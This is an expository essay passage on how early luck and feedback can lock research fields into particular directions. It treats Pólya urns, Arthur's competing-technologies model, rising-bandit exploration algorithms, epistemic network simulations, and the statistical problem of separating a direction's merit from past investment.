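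If A and B have equal merit and A has 60% of the investment, the probability that A receives the next unit is 55% when g is 0.5, 60% when g is 1 and 69% when g is 2. A's share therefore tends to fall back towards a half when g is 0.5, has no tendency to move when g is 1, and tends to grow when g is 2.

*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) derives the long-run shares in such processes. If g is below 1, each direction's share settles at a fixed value that does not depend on the early draws. The ratio of A's share to B's is the ratio of their weights raised to the power 1/(1 − g), so feedback in this range magnifies differences in merit. With g = 0.5, a direction with twice the weight of its rival ends up with 80% of the investment. A direction with only 10% more weight ends up with 55% if g is 0.5 and 72% if g is 0.9.

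If g is exactly 1 and the weights differ, the better direction's share eventually approaches 100%, whatever happened at the start, but this can take a very long time. Investment in the worse direction grows roughly as investment in the better one raised to the power w_worse/w_better. Suppose both start with one unit and the better direction has 10% more weight. The worse direction will typically still have about 22% of the total when the better one has received a million units, and about 13% when it has received a billion.

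If g is above 1, one direction receives every unit from some point on, and it may be the worse one. To see why, suppose each direction gains units at random moments, independently of the other. The average wait for its next unit is 1/(w·n^g), which shortens as the direction grows. Mathematicians have proved that the order in which the two directions gain units follows the urn's rule exactly. With g = 2 and w = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so a direction would receive infinitely many units in a finite time. Whichever direction does so first, the other gains no more units in the urn. With g = 1, the waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so both directions keep receiving units forever.

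### How often the worse direction wins

Take g = 2, one unit in each direction and equal merit. The first choice is a coin toss. Suppose it goes to A, which then has two units. A's chance of the next unit is 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5, then 9/10, then 16/17, and so on. The probability that A also receives every later unit is the product of all these fractions:

4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × 25/26 × … ≈ 0.54

The product falls to 0.60 after nine factors, and the infinitely many that remain lower it only to 0.54. So in more than half of all histories, the direction chosen first receives every later unit.

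Now let B have twice A's weight. A's chance of the first unit is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, and its chances of the next ones, if it keeps winning, are 4/6, 9/11 and 16/18. The probability that A receives every unit from the first onwards is

1/3 × 4/6 × 9/11 × 16/18 × … ≈ 0.10

A known formula for such products confirms both results. If the rival has *c* times the weight, the probability that a direction receives every unit is π√c / sinh(π√c), where sinh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/2. For c = 1 this gives 0.272. Either direction could receive every unit, so the probability that one of them does is twice that, or 0.544. For c = 2 the formula gives 0.1045.

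The worse direction, A, can also win after losing some of the early choices. The two clocks let us add up all the ways A can take over, which gives a total probability of about 0.20. So a direction that is twice as attractive at equal investment still has about a one-in-five chance of disappearing when the start is even and the feedback is strong.

Chance matters much less once both directions have received a lot of investment. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that the direction with the larger value of w·n^(g−1) then almost certainly wins. For g = 2 this value is w·n, so a direction with 300 units will almost always beat one that is twice as good but has only 100. Small leads are also very stable in a large urn. According to *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, if two equal options compete under such feedback and one has 52% of a very large number of balls, its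 share will almost certainly never fall to 51%.

However, a direction can succeed for a long time and still lose. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) covers options with different exponents. If the eventual winner's exponent is much higher than the loser's and the takeover happens to come late, the loser typically receives most of the early units, until the winner suddenly starts to receive every new one.

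### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The urn model doesn't explain why people choose as they do. W. Brian Arthur, the economist whose payoffs Liebowitz and Margolis borrowed for their two towns, built a model in which every choice is rational. He first described it in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Four leading journals rejected the original paper over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*. It appeared in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* and became a standard reference on lock-in.

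In the model, people arrive one at a time, and each must permanently adopt technology A or technology B. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. In the invented example below, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 17 + 2·n_A | 10 + 2·n_B |
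| Type S | 10 + 2·n_A | 25 + 2·n_B |

At first everyone follows their own preference, so A's lead over B rises by one whenever an R arrives and falls by one whenever an S arrives. Since they arrive in random order, the lead moves up and down like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. But once A leads by eight, even an S does better with A, because eight extra adopters are worth 16 and the S's preference for B is worth only 15. From then on everyone chooses A. Likewise, everyone chooses B once B leads by four. Mathematicians call these two points absorbing barriers, because the process never leaves them.

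The lead starts at zero, four steps from B's barrier and eight from A's. By a standard result on gambling, the chance of reaching A's barrier first is 4/(4 + 8), or one in three, and reaching either barrier takes 32 arrivals on average. B would be the better choice for the whole group, because the fixed part of the payoff would average 17.5 if everyone adopted B, compared with 13.5 if everyone adopted A. So the group settles on the worse technology a third of the time, even though every member chose sensibly.

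The mix of arrivals strongly affects this result. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online summary, gives a formula for unequal numbers of the two types. If six arrivals in ten are type R, the chance that A wins rises from 33% to 81%, although B would still have the higher average payoff, at 16 against 14.2. In research, the types might correspond to what students have learned before they choose a topic. A department that trains slightly more people in one method may then have a disproportionately large effect on the outcome.

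Arthur also points out that subsidies become ineffective after lock-in. If A leads by 50 in the example, a subsidy for B must exceed 85 to persuade the next S and 107 to persuade the next R. Both thresholds rise by two with every further adopter of A. A subsidy below both thresholds changes nothing, though a much larger one could lock in B.

Arthur's model can produce a bad outcome even without luck. If all adopters are alike, A yields 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, and B yields 9 plus 3 for each, the first person will choose A, and so will everyone after them. After ten adopters, A yields 20, but B would have yielded 39 if they had all chosen it instead. The group never finds this out because nobody has a reason to be the first to choose B. This may be closer to the history of neural networks than the random walk is, since neural networks did poorly with little investment and improved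 greatly with more.

Arthur suggests the petrol car as a real example. Petrol engines gained a small lead over steam engines in America between 1896 and 1898. He cites engineering studies from the 1970s suggesting that steam might have been better if engineers had developed it properly. He warns that such claims need caution, and nobody has tested steam cars with equal investment.

### What the models leave out

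The urn and Arthur's model both start with a fixed set of options, but researchers keep inventing new directions. Strong feedback should make it almost impossible for these to grow. With g = 2, a new direction with one unit has only about a 1% chance of ever receiving a second if it competes against an equally good direction with 100 units. If the new direction is ten times as good, the chance is still only about 10%. Yet statistical methods displaced rule-based speech recognition, and neural networks later displaced statistical translation. A fixed exponent of 2 therefore can't completely describe AI research.

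Part of the explanation is that outside events, which neither model includes, can change the weights, as the video game market did by paying for GPUs. Established directions can also run out of improvements, which should weaken lock-in. Arthur notes that if the benefits of adoption level off, both technologies may keep a share of the market.

Investment in one direction often helps others too. A faster GPU or a better version of PyTorch is useful to almost everyone who trains neural networks. Pemantle describes a variant of the urn, due to Bernard Friedman, that can represent this. Each draw adds many balls of the drawn colour and a few of the other. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the shares still tend to 50% in the long run, whatever the early draws were, but the number of draws would have to grow by a factor of about 10^150 to halve the average imbalance.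 If a tenth of the new balls go to the other colour, a 32-fold increase is enough. Shared tools can therefore undo an accidental lead within a realistic time only if a substantial part of each investment also helps the other direction.

Researchers also choose directions simultaneously, before they can see one another's results. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) examines a process that adds a batch of balls at each step and places each ball independently. With a feedback exponent above 1, one bin still receives all but a negligible share of the balls. But if the batches grow fast enough, the other bins keep receiving a few. A rapidly growing field might therefore retain small groups working on unfashionable methods.

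Finally, the people in these models do not look ahead. Arthur's adopters cannot wait for a technology to improve, and they ignore what later arrivals will do. Arthur found that giving adopters rational expectations can make lock-in worse, as David suspected happened with typewriter buyers. A planner who could direct many choices at once would have options that individual adopters lack.

### The exponent in real science

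Whether early accidents matter in the long run depends mainly on whether g is above or below 1, but g is hard to measure. Gottfried and Grosskinsky say that feedback functions of this kind "can barely be measured in real systems". In principle, one could observe how the odds of the next choice change as a lead grows. If A's investment goes from twice B's to four times B's, the odds that the next researcher chooses A should double if g is 1 and quadruple if g is 2. This works only if the relative merit of the two directions stays the same in the meantime, which is a strong assumption when researchers are still improving the methods.

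Better measurements exist for citations. Hawoong Jeong, Zoltán Néda and Albert-László Barabási reported in 2003 that the rate at which a paper gains citations rises roughly in proportion to the number it already has (an exponent near 1). They also found an exponent below 1 for how scientists gain new co-authors. But adding a citation takes almost no effort, whereas changing direction may take a researcher years, so the exponent for directions could be quite different.

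The exponent can be high even when returns diminish. Suppose a direction's results improve only with the square root of its investment, but researchers are so selective that they choose directions in proportion to the fourth power of their results. Then g = 0.5 × 4 = 2. Leaderboards that draw attention to the top score may increase selectivity, much as the ranked list of songs made success more unequal in the experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts. However, selectivity also magnifies differences in merit. With the fourth power, a method whose results are 10% better at equal investment would have 46% more weight.

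Koch and Peterson's publication counts provide a rough check on the exponent. An exponent above 1 implies that the losing directions eventually stop receiving investment, but the number of papers on deep learning's rivals held steady after 2012. That looks more like an exponent near 1 and a real advantage for deep learning, though the data end in 2018, too early to rule out a higher exponent.

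## Choosing among directions that improve with effort

A funder who directed a whole field's effort could avoid the chance outcomes of an urn, but would still have to choose a direction before knowing how good each one could become. Mathematicians study such choices with the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player has a fixed number of pulls and several machines with unknown payoffs. Each pull yields a payoff and information about that machine, so the player has to divide the pulls between the machine that looks best and others that may be better.

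In the standard problem, a machine's average payoff never changes. But a research direction improves as people work on it, so its early results can be a poor guide to its later ones.

### Rising bandits

*Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (Heidari, Kearns and Roth, 2016) studied a version of the bandit problem in which an option's payoff depends on how often the player has chosen it. The motivation was crowdsourcing, where workers get better with practice at tasks such as tracing neurons in brain images. If the payoffs rise with diminishing returns, the problem is now usually called a rising bandit.

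Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Rising Rested Bandits*, define it as follows. A player chooses among K options for T rounds. Option i has an expected payoff μ_i(n), between 0 and 1, on its nth use. Its growth from one use to the next is

γ_i(n) = μ_i(n+1) − μ_i(n)

Each use of an option either raises its payoff or leaves it unchanged, and never adds more than the previous use did. This second property is concavity. An option's payoff stays the same when nobody uses it. The function μ_i is therefore a response curve, with investment measured in uses.

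The player's regret is the highest total that someone who knew all the curves could have collected, minus the player's own total. A good strategy's regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a player has 100 rounds and two options. Option A always gives a reward of 0.3. Option B gives a reward of n/100 on its nth use, but the player doesn't know whether that reward will stop rising at 0.2 or continue to 1.

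| Strategy | Total if B stops at 0.2 | Total if B keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| A in every round | 30 | 30 |
| B in every round | 18.1 | 50.5 |
| A for 50 rounds, B for 50 | 23.1 | 27.75 |
| B for 21 rounds, then the better option | 26 | 50.5 |

### When concentration is right

Heidari and colleagues proved that a player who knew the curves should choose one option and use it in every round. If a plan uses both A and B, and A's last payoff is at least as high as B's last, then every use of B can be replaced with a further use of A. Each added use pays at least as much as A's last use in the original plan, and so at least as much as any use of B, which means the total can't fall. The argument requires only that an option's payoff never falls as it is used more, so it holds even without diminishing returns.

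The even split in the table is an example. If B keeps rising, the split yields less than putting all the effort into either option, because B gets only half the effort and doesn't reach the higher part of its curve.

So a field that puts nearly all its effort into one direction may be doing what a fully informed planner would do, though it may also have picked the wrong direction. The theorem assumes that the directions don't help each other and that none of them runs out of results. If payoffs fall with use, Heidari and colleagues show that the best plan is always to take the option with the highest next payoff, which can mean switching often. Many research directions probably improve for years and then decline. Heidari and colleagues left this case open, and they note that combining their two strategies does not solve it.

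### The price of a test

A player who tries each option once sees 0.3 from A and 0.01 from B, and chooses A. After 20 uses of each, A still leads by 0.3 to 0.2. Heidari and colleagues point out that the best option can have the lowest first payoff. A player who always chooses the option with the best result so far will then never use it again.

The 21st use of B shows whether B keeps rising, since it yields 0.21 if so and 0.2 if not. If B has stopped rising, it will have yielded 2.3 by then, while A would have yielded 6.3 in the same rounds, so a failed test loses 4. If B would have kept rising, never testing it forgoes 20.5. The test is therefore worthwhile if the chance that B keeps rising is above 4/(4 + 20.5), or about 16%.

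The test also has to come early. With 59 rounds left, a B that keeps rising would earn 17.7 in total, the same as A. A player who has already spent 41 rounds on A therefore has no reason to test B, although B may have been the better choice at the start. In a longer game, a test is worthwhile at much worse odds. If the game lasts 1,000 rounds and B stays at 1 once it gets there, a failed test still loses only 4, while never testing can forgo 650, so a 0.6% chance that B keeps rising is enough to justify a test.

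### Why no strategy is safe

In this example, 21 rounds are enough to find out. Metelli, Trovò and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Rising Bandits*, showed how bad things can get without diminishing returns. For any strategy, there is a case in which its regret is at least

γ_max · T / 12

rounded down, where γ_max is the largest growth allowed in one step.

Fiandri and colleagues prove this with two cases that look identical at first. In both, one option always yields 0.5, and the other yields nothing for its first T/3 uses, where T is the number of rounds. After that, the second option yields 1 in the first case and still yields 0 in the second. If T is 120, the player can't tell the cases apart during the first 40 rounds. Each of those rounds loses 0.5 in the first case if spent on the steady option, or in the second case if spent on the other option. The losses in the two cases therefore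 add up to at least 20, so at least one of them must be 10 or more, which is T/12. If the largest allowed step is smaller than 1, the rewards and the loss shrink in proportion.

Diminishing returns rule out such jumps, but Fiandri and colleagues show that every strategy still has a case in which its regret is at least T/64. This time the uncertain option gives a reward of n/T on its nth use, and the reward either stops rising at 0.5 or continues to 1. The steady option's reward is midway between what the uncertain option would average in the two cases if it were used in every round. Each round on the wrong option loses at least 1/16 on average, and whichever option a strategy chooses in each of the first T/2 rounds is wrong in one of the two cases. The losses across the two cases therefore add up to at least T/32, so the loss in at least one case is T/64 or more.

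Over 100 rounds, the steady option yields about 0.44 per round, or 44.1 in total. The uncertain option yields 37.75 in total if it stops rising at 0.5 and 50.5 if it keeps rising. The player can't tell which case is true until the 51st use of the uncertain option. By then it yields at least 0.5 per round, more than the steady option, so the player has no reason to switch back in either case.

These results seem to contradict Heidari and colleagues, who found a strategy whose regret grows more slowly than T for any set of rising, concave curves. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) explains the difference. Heidari and colleagues fix the curves first and then let T grow. A curve that never falls and can't exceed 1 must eventually level off, so if the game is long enough, testing takes up only a small part of the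 game. In the impossibility proofs, the curves stretch with T, so the moment that reveals the best curve always comes late.

The important question for research is therefore whether a direction's quality becomes clear within a small part of the time a field has. Fiandri and colleagues show that if the two cases look identical for at most T^β uses, with β below 1, their lower limit on regret falls from T/64 to T^β/32. For 10,000 rounds and β = 0.5, it falls from 156 to 3. But nobody can determine β for a real research direction in advance.

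### Extrapolating the latest growth

Heidari and colleagues propose a cautious strategy that uses all the remaining options equally and drops one only when the most it could earn is no more than the least another is sure to earn. In the 100-round example, if B keeps rising, the player uses each option 37 times before dropping A and ends up with 31.3, hardly more than the 30 from never trying B. Dividing effort equally until the answer is certain gives up a lot of reward, because the better option improves only when someone uses it.

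Metelli and colleagues introduced a less cautious algorithm, R-ed-UCB, which Fiandri and colleagues analyse further. In round t, it gives an option with N earlier uses the score

μ_i(N) + (t − N) · [μ_i(N) − μ_i(N−1)]

and picks the option with the highest score. The part in square brackets is the option's latest growth. The score is roughly the payoff the option would have reached by now if the player had used it in every round and its growth had not slowed since its last use. Growth never speeds up in a rising bandit, so the score is optimistic.

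In the example, the algorithm first uses each option twice. A's score then stays at 0.3, while B's score in round t is t/100 as long as B is rising, so the algorithm uses A until round 30 and then switches to B. If B stops at 0.2, its 21st use shows no growth and its score drops to 0.2. The algorithm then returns to A, having earned 4 less than if it had used A throughout. If B keeps rising, the algorithm stays with it and earns 34.7. That is 15.8 less than it would have earned by using B from the start, but in a game of 1,000 rounds the loss would be only 19.6.

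The algorithm's guarantee depends on how quickly the curves flatten. If payoffs are free of noise, its regret is at most

2K + K · T^q · Υ

where Υ is a sum over the first T/K uses. For each use, it takes the largest growth of any option and raises it to the power q, which can be any number from 0 to 1 and is chosen to make the limit as small as possible. If growth shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², the regret is roughly proportional to the square root of T. If it shrinks only as fast as 1/n, the guarantee is no better than T itself.

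Noise makes the problem harder because the algorithm projects the latest growth over many rounds, which turns a small error in measuring that growth into a large one. The version for noisy payoffs therefore averages over a window of recent uses and adds an allowance for uncertainty. Its regret bound includes a term that grows as T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, even when the curves flatten quickly.

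The algorithm also fails if a direction shows no progress for a long time and then improves rapidly. If the first two uses show no growth, the algorithm projects none and never selects that direction again. Neural networks may have been a case like this.

Fiandri and colleagues used 50,000 film reviews to test how well R-ed-UCB chose among seven programs, each of which learned to classify reviews as it was used. R-ed-UCB had lower regret than six general-purpose bandit algorithms, but one of those six did better in a simulation with 15 options.

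### Random draws and forced trials

That better algorithm was a form of Thompson sampling, one of the most widely used bandit methods. The method keeps a probability distribution over each option's possible payoffs. In each round, it draws one random value from every distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. An option that has been tried only a few times has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tried again.

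With a rising option, the poor early results count against it even after it has improved. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2025), in *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, therefore add a period of forced exploration, in which the player uses every option a fixed number of times before the draws begin. How long this period should be depends on a number they call σ. It is the number of uses after which the best option's average payoff so far is higher than the average any rival would reach over the whole game. The expected number of rounds spent on each worse option is then at most of the order of

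σ + log(T) / gap²

where the gap is the difference between the two averages. This guarantee doesn't require diminishing returns, so it also covers directions that take off late.

But σ can be large. In the 100-round example, a B that keeps rising needs 60 uses before its average exceeds 0.3, although its 21st use already shows that it hasn't stopped rising. Using both options 60 times would take 120 rounds, which is more than the player has but would fit in a game of 1,000 rounds. Fiandri and colleagues also prove that the worst-case regret of any strategy is at least K(σ − 2)/64, as long as σ is less than about half of T, so no algorithm can always avoid the loss caused by a good option's slow start.

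In the simulation with 15 options and 100,000 rounds, the method with forced exploration spent the first 30,000 rounds on it and suffered heavy losses, but caught up with R-ed-UCB after about 50,000. On the film reviews, ordinary Thompson sampling with no forced exploration beat R-ed-UCB. Special methods for rising options may therefore be unnecessary when the best option stands out early, though this is only one dataset.

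All of these strategies count the payoff in every round. But a field may care only about finding the best method in the end, as when doctors want a cure and don't mind how many trials fail. Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2024) study this goal in *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*. A player has a fixed budget of rounds and must then name the option that would give the highest payoff after T uses. Poor payoffs during the search don't matter, but Mussi and colleagues prove that the player still needs a sufficiently large budget, because curves that flatten late take many uses to tell apart.

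### When there are many directions

A real field offers far more than two directions. Blum and Ravichandran study how the problem scales with the number of options, k, and mention choosing a research area as one application. They compare the player's expected total with that of the best option.

In their hard case, the payoffs of all k options rise at the same rate until each option has been used T/√k times. All but one then stop rising at a payoff of 1/√k, while the exception continues to 1. In T rounds, a player can test only about √k options long enough to see whether they keep rising. With 100 options, the player can test 10 and has a one in ten chance of finding the exception. No strategy can earn, on average, more than 30% of what the exceptional option would have earned.

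Their strategy comes within a constant factor of this limit. The player picks an option at random and stays with it as long as its payoff stays on or above a straight line that rises from zero to the best option's final payoff in round T. Once the payoff falls below the line, the player drops the option and picks another at random. Because returns diminish, the best option's payoff never falls below this line, so the player never drops it.

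The random order matters because, for any fixed order of testing, there is a case in which the best option comes last, and the worst-case loss then grows with k instead of √k. The player also needs to know the best option's final payoff. If the player doesn't know it, Blum and Ravichandran have the player spend half the game using every option equally to estimate it, which weakens the guarantee by a factor of log k. They also show that similar guarantees hold if only the single highest payoff counts, which is closer to how people judge research.

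### Communities without a planner

In a real field, many people choose for themselves. Robin Cowan analysed the consequences in *Tortoises and Hares* (1991), which contains the model of technologies of unknown merit that Liebowitz and Margolis discuss. Suppose technology A is worth 50 to every user, while B has a 30% chance of being worth 80 and is otherwise worth 30. B is worth 45 on average, so no user acting alone will try it. If one trial would reveal B's value to 100 later users, a planner should arrange it. The trial loses 5 on average, but it has a 30% chance of letting the later users gain 30 each, an average total gain of 900.

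Even a planner can end up with the worse technology. If evidence is noisy, a good technology may do badly in its first few trials. A planner who values early payoffs more than distant ones will at some point sensibly stop testing it, and there will then be no new evidence to correct the mistake.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how the spread of results affects this risk. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he simulated scientists choosing between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist uses the treatment they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they communicate with. Only scientists who use the new treatment produce evidence about it.

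Zollman found that communities where everyone saw all the results settled on a treatment faster, but communities with fewer contacts were more likely to settle on the better one. If everyone hears about an unlucky series of trials at once, they may all give up on the new treatment. When results spread slowly, some scientists keep testing it long enough to correct the error.

His later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), uses the history of stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. In the paper's simulations, stubborn scientists could also preserve diversity, but when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, the community took too long to agree.

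Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the settings of Zollman's model in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that fewer contacts helped only when the treatments were nearly equal, the trials small and the scientists few. The difference between treatments matters because it affects how often trials give misleading results. If the new treatment works for 51% of patients and the old one for 50%, about 38% of trials with 100 patients will have fewer than 50 successes and make the new treatment look worse. If the new treatment works for 60%, fewer than 2% will. When misleading results are that rare, sharing everything is faster and hardly riskier.

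This objection seems strong enough to rule out slower publication as a general remedy. Slower sharing would probably do even more harm when directions improve with effort, a possibility Zollman's model leaves out. Suppose ten researchers each try B for two rounds and keep their code to themselves. Each sees payoffs of 0.01 and 0.02, and none learns whether B's payoff rises past 0.2. A group that shared its code could learn this by working on B for 21 rounds.

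A better remedy is deliberate exploration, in which someone funds trials that no individual would choose to run. The bandit results suggest giving a few neglected directions enough effort to show whether they are still improving, rather than giving many directions a little each. They also suggest starting early and agreeing in advance how much progress would justify continuing. Most of these trials will fail, and even a long trial may end before a direction starts to improve quickly. A funder, a large laboratory or a company that runs many research agents can absorb such losses, but a doctoral student usually can't, because 21 poor rounds may use up the whole degree.

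## Why research records confuse merit with investment

A funder choosing a few neglected directions to test will probably start from the record of what has worked so far. A doctoral student looking for a topic will probably do the same, as will an AI model that learns from published papers which ideas tend to succeed. All three use results to judge merit, but the directions with the best results have usually received more investment too, partly because their earlier results were good.

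Statisticians often draw such problems as diagrams in which an arrow means that one quantity influences another. Here, one arrow runs from merit to results and another from investment to results. A third runs from this year's results to next year's investment, because researchers and funders move towards whatever has just worked. Accidents, such as a cheap chip designed for games becoming available, also affect investment. The learner wants to know how much merit contributed, but sees only results that merit and investment produced together.

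A confounder is a hidden cause of both a choice and its outcome, which makes the choice look like the cause of the outcome. Past investment is a confounder in research. It gives a direction tools and a reputation that attract researchers, and the tools then help their projects succeed. Someone who notices only that people in this direction do well may conclude that the direction itself is better.

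### A worked example

Suppose a direction's result equals its merit plus 0.05 for each unit of investment. Direction A has a merit of 0.5 and has received 10 units, so its result is 1.0. Direction B has a merit of 0.6 and has received 2 units, so its result is 0.7. A learner who knows only the two results divides 17 new units in proportion to them, giving 10 to A and 7 to B.

| | Units in A | Units in B | Result of A | Result of B | A's lead |
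|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record | 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| After the learner's 17 units | 20 | 9 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| If both had received 6 units | 6 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

B is the better direction at equal investment, but A leads in the record, and the learner's decision widens that lead. If the learner had trusted the record completely and given A all 17 units, the lead would have grown to 1.15. In both cases A stays ahead, as the learner expected, which may look like confirmation. Splitting the new units equally would not have exposed the mistake either, because A would still have had eight units more than B and its lead would have stayed at 0.3.

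Even a learner who knows how many units each direction has received can't rank them from this record alone. If each unit adds *b* to a result, A's merit exceeds B's by 0.3 − 8*b*, so A is better if *b* is below 0.0375 and worse if it is above. The learner can't work out *b* from a single pair of results.

### The urn and the coin

A longer history does not always help. In the Pólya urn, each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. If the colours represent research directions, early luck attracts later investment although neither direction is better. By contrast, a coin with a fixed bias represents a direction whose appeal doesn't depend on past choices. Someone picks the bias at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and then tosses the coin repeatedly without revealing the bias.

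Take the sequence red, red, black. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour produces it with probability

1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

A coin that lands red with probability *p* produces it with probability p²(1 − p). The average over all possible values of *p* is

∫₀¹ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

The order of the colours doesn't affect the probability. For red, black, red, the urn gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is again 1/12. Both processes produce any particular sequence of *k* red and *m* black results with probability k!·m!/(k + m + 1)!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Since the probabilities agree for every sequence, no sequence, however long, is evidence for one process over the other. If 900 of 1,000 researchers chose A, the list of their choices can't show whether they were following one another or responding to a lasting advantage.

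Pemantle explains the match with a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If the probability of a sequence depends only on how many results of each colour it contains, not their order, the process is equivalent to picking a bias at random and then tossing a coin with that bias. An urn that starts with other numbers of balls also has this property. According to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), the urn's share of one colour settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution, which can make some biases more likely than others.

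Pemantle calls the property a stroke of luck, and most urns lack it. With a feedback exponent of 2, for example, the sequence red, red, black has a probability of 4%, and the sequence red, black, red has 5%. With a coin of fixed bias, both orders would be equally likely. A learner who watched A's share of new choices climb steadily could therefore rule out a fixed bias. But the share might also have climbed because A became better for outside reasons, such as the release of a chip that suited it.

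The difficulty also arises with events that happen at irregular times. *A class of non-identifiable stochastic models* (1977) reports that, under fairly weak conditions, a single history of such events looks as if it came from a process with its own constant rate. This applies, for example, to Pólya's model of accidents, in which each accident makes another more likely.

### State dependence and heterogeneity

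Economists face the same problem in explaining why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Heckman distinguishes two explanations in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) and returns to the subject in *Identifying the Hand of the Past* (1991). Under true state dependence, unemployment itself changes a person's prospects, for instance because they miss out on work experience. Under heterogeneity, people differ in lasting ways that nobody has measured, and past unemployment only reveals those differences. Similarly, a research direction may keep succeeding because its early successes led to better tools, which is state dependence, or because it was better all along, which is heterogeneity.

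Heterogeneity alone can look very much like state dependence. Suppose half the people in a group have a 90% chance of working in any given year and the other half have a 10% chance, whether or not they worked before. Of those who worked last year, 82% will work this year, compared with 18% of those who did not. Someone who overlooked the difference between the two halves would conclude that having a job makes people far more likely to have one later.

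Heckman found this error in real data on married women in the United States. Methods that poorly accounted for lasting differences between the women greatly overstated how much past employment affected current employment. With better methods, he still found an important effect for women past their childbearing years, but only a weak one for younger women.

People who judge research without considering investment mistake state dependence for merit. Critics who attribute every long success to lock-in make the opposite mistake.

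The difference matters for policy. Heckman describes a disagreement about whether briefly reducing unemployment also lowers it in the long run. The economist Edmund Phelps argued that it does, because more people gain experience. Cripps and Tarling assumed that past unemployment does not affect later unemployment, in which case a short-term policy has no lasting benefit. Similarly, a temporary grant to direction B has a lasting effect only if it changes what B can do later.

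Statisticians first discussed the problem systematically in research on accidents. They wanted to know whether one accident made a worker more likely to have another, or whether some workers were accident-prone. Heckman credits Grace Bates and Jerzy Neyman with showing in 1951 that answering this question requires each worker's accident history, not just their total number of accidents.

Heckman notes that if a Pólya urn adds the same number of balls for either colour, a population of identical urns produces the same data as a population of coins whose biases follow a beta distribution, so even many histories cannot distinguish them. They can be distinguished if the additions differ. Suppose each urn starts with one red and one black ball, and a red ball goes back with an extra red one but a black ball goes back alone. Red then black has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and black then red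 has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, whereas a coin gives both orders the same probability. Research may be closer to this version, because a success leaves tools behind and a failure often leaves very little. But a learner could use the difference only if the record included the failures and their order.

### Ways to separate merit from investment

If the same directions have competed in several separate communities, a learner can compare the outcomes. A direction that wins on merit should do about equally well in all of them, while one that owes its position to early luck should win in some and lose in others, as the middling songs did in the eight worlds of the music experiment. This comparison works only if each direction has the same merit in every community. Otherwise, the communities are like coins with different biases, and Heckman's result applies again.

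The communities also have to develop independently, which is rare when researchers in a science read the same papers and buy the same chips. Mabrok describes a partial exception in early theories of how wings produce lift. The Cambridge school of mathematical physics dismissed the circulation theory that the engineer Frederick Lanchester had proposed as early as 1894, while engineers in Göttingen adopted a similar approach and got workable predictions. The split suggests that local training and status influenced the choice. But the British later accepted the German theory, as we would expect if it was better, and two communities are too few to measure the role of luck.

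With only one history, a learner can try to subtract the effect of investment. In the worked example, A's result rose by 0.5 when A received ten more units, so each unit added 0.05. Subtracting 0.05 per unit leaves 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, which are the correct merits. This works only if the learner counts all the investment. If three of A's first ten units went into a software library that nobody counted, A would seem to have a merit of 0.65 and wrongly rank above B.

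Real records have larger gaps. A paper may state how much computing the final training run used, but it seldom lists the failed runs, the months of tuning or the years that other people spent on the software. Some investment, such as the development of GPUs, doesn't belong to any single direction. The learner also has to know how results depend on investment. Returns usually diminish, so the value of A's twentieth unit of investment may be a poor guide to the value of B's third.

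Heckman introduces the problem of unmeasured differences with a simple method that compares each person with themselves at different times, which removes whatever stays constant. For research directions, this would remove merit and leave the effect of investment. But it requires long histories. With two years of data, a person who worked in the first year can only continue or stop in the second, so the simplest version of the method can't show that work encourages more work, even when it does. Heckman's own estimates come from a more general model that lets the unmeasured differences change, and he found that among married women they tended to fade over time. For research directions, the simple comparison would mislead if merit changed, or if funders moved in because they already expected an improvement.

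Researchers can sometimes use an outside event to estimate the effect of investment. Economists call an event an instrument if it changes investment and affects the results in no other way. Suppose a games company happens to release a tool equivalent to four units of investment in B, and B's result then rises by 0.2 more than the results of similar directions. Each unit of investment raises B's result by about 0.05.

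It is hard to be sure that an event had no other effect. Cheap GPUs helped neural networks, but large labelled datasets appeared in the same years, so nobody can credit the whole improvement to the chips. In one part of his study, Heckman had to make what he called "an assumption that could easily be challenged", that local unemployment affected women's wages but had no other influence on whether they worked.

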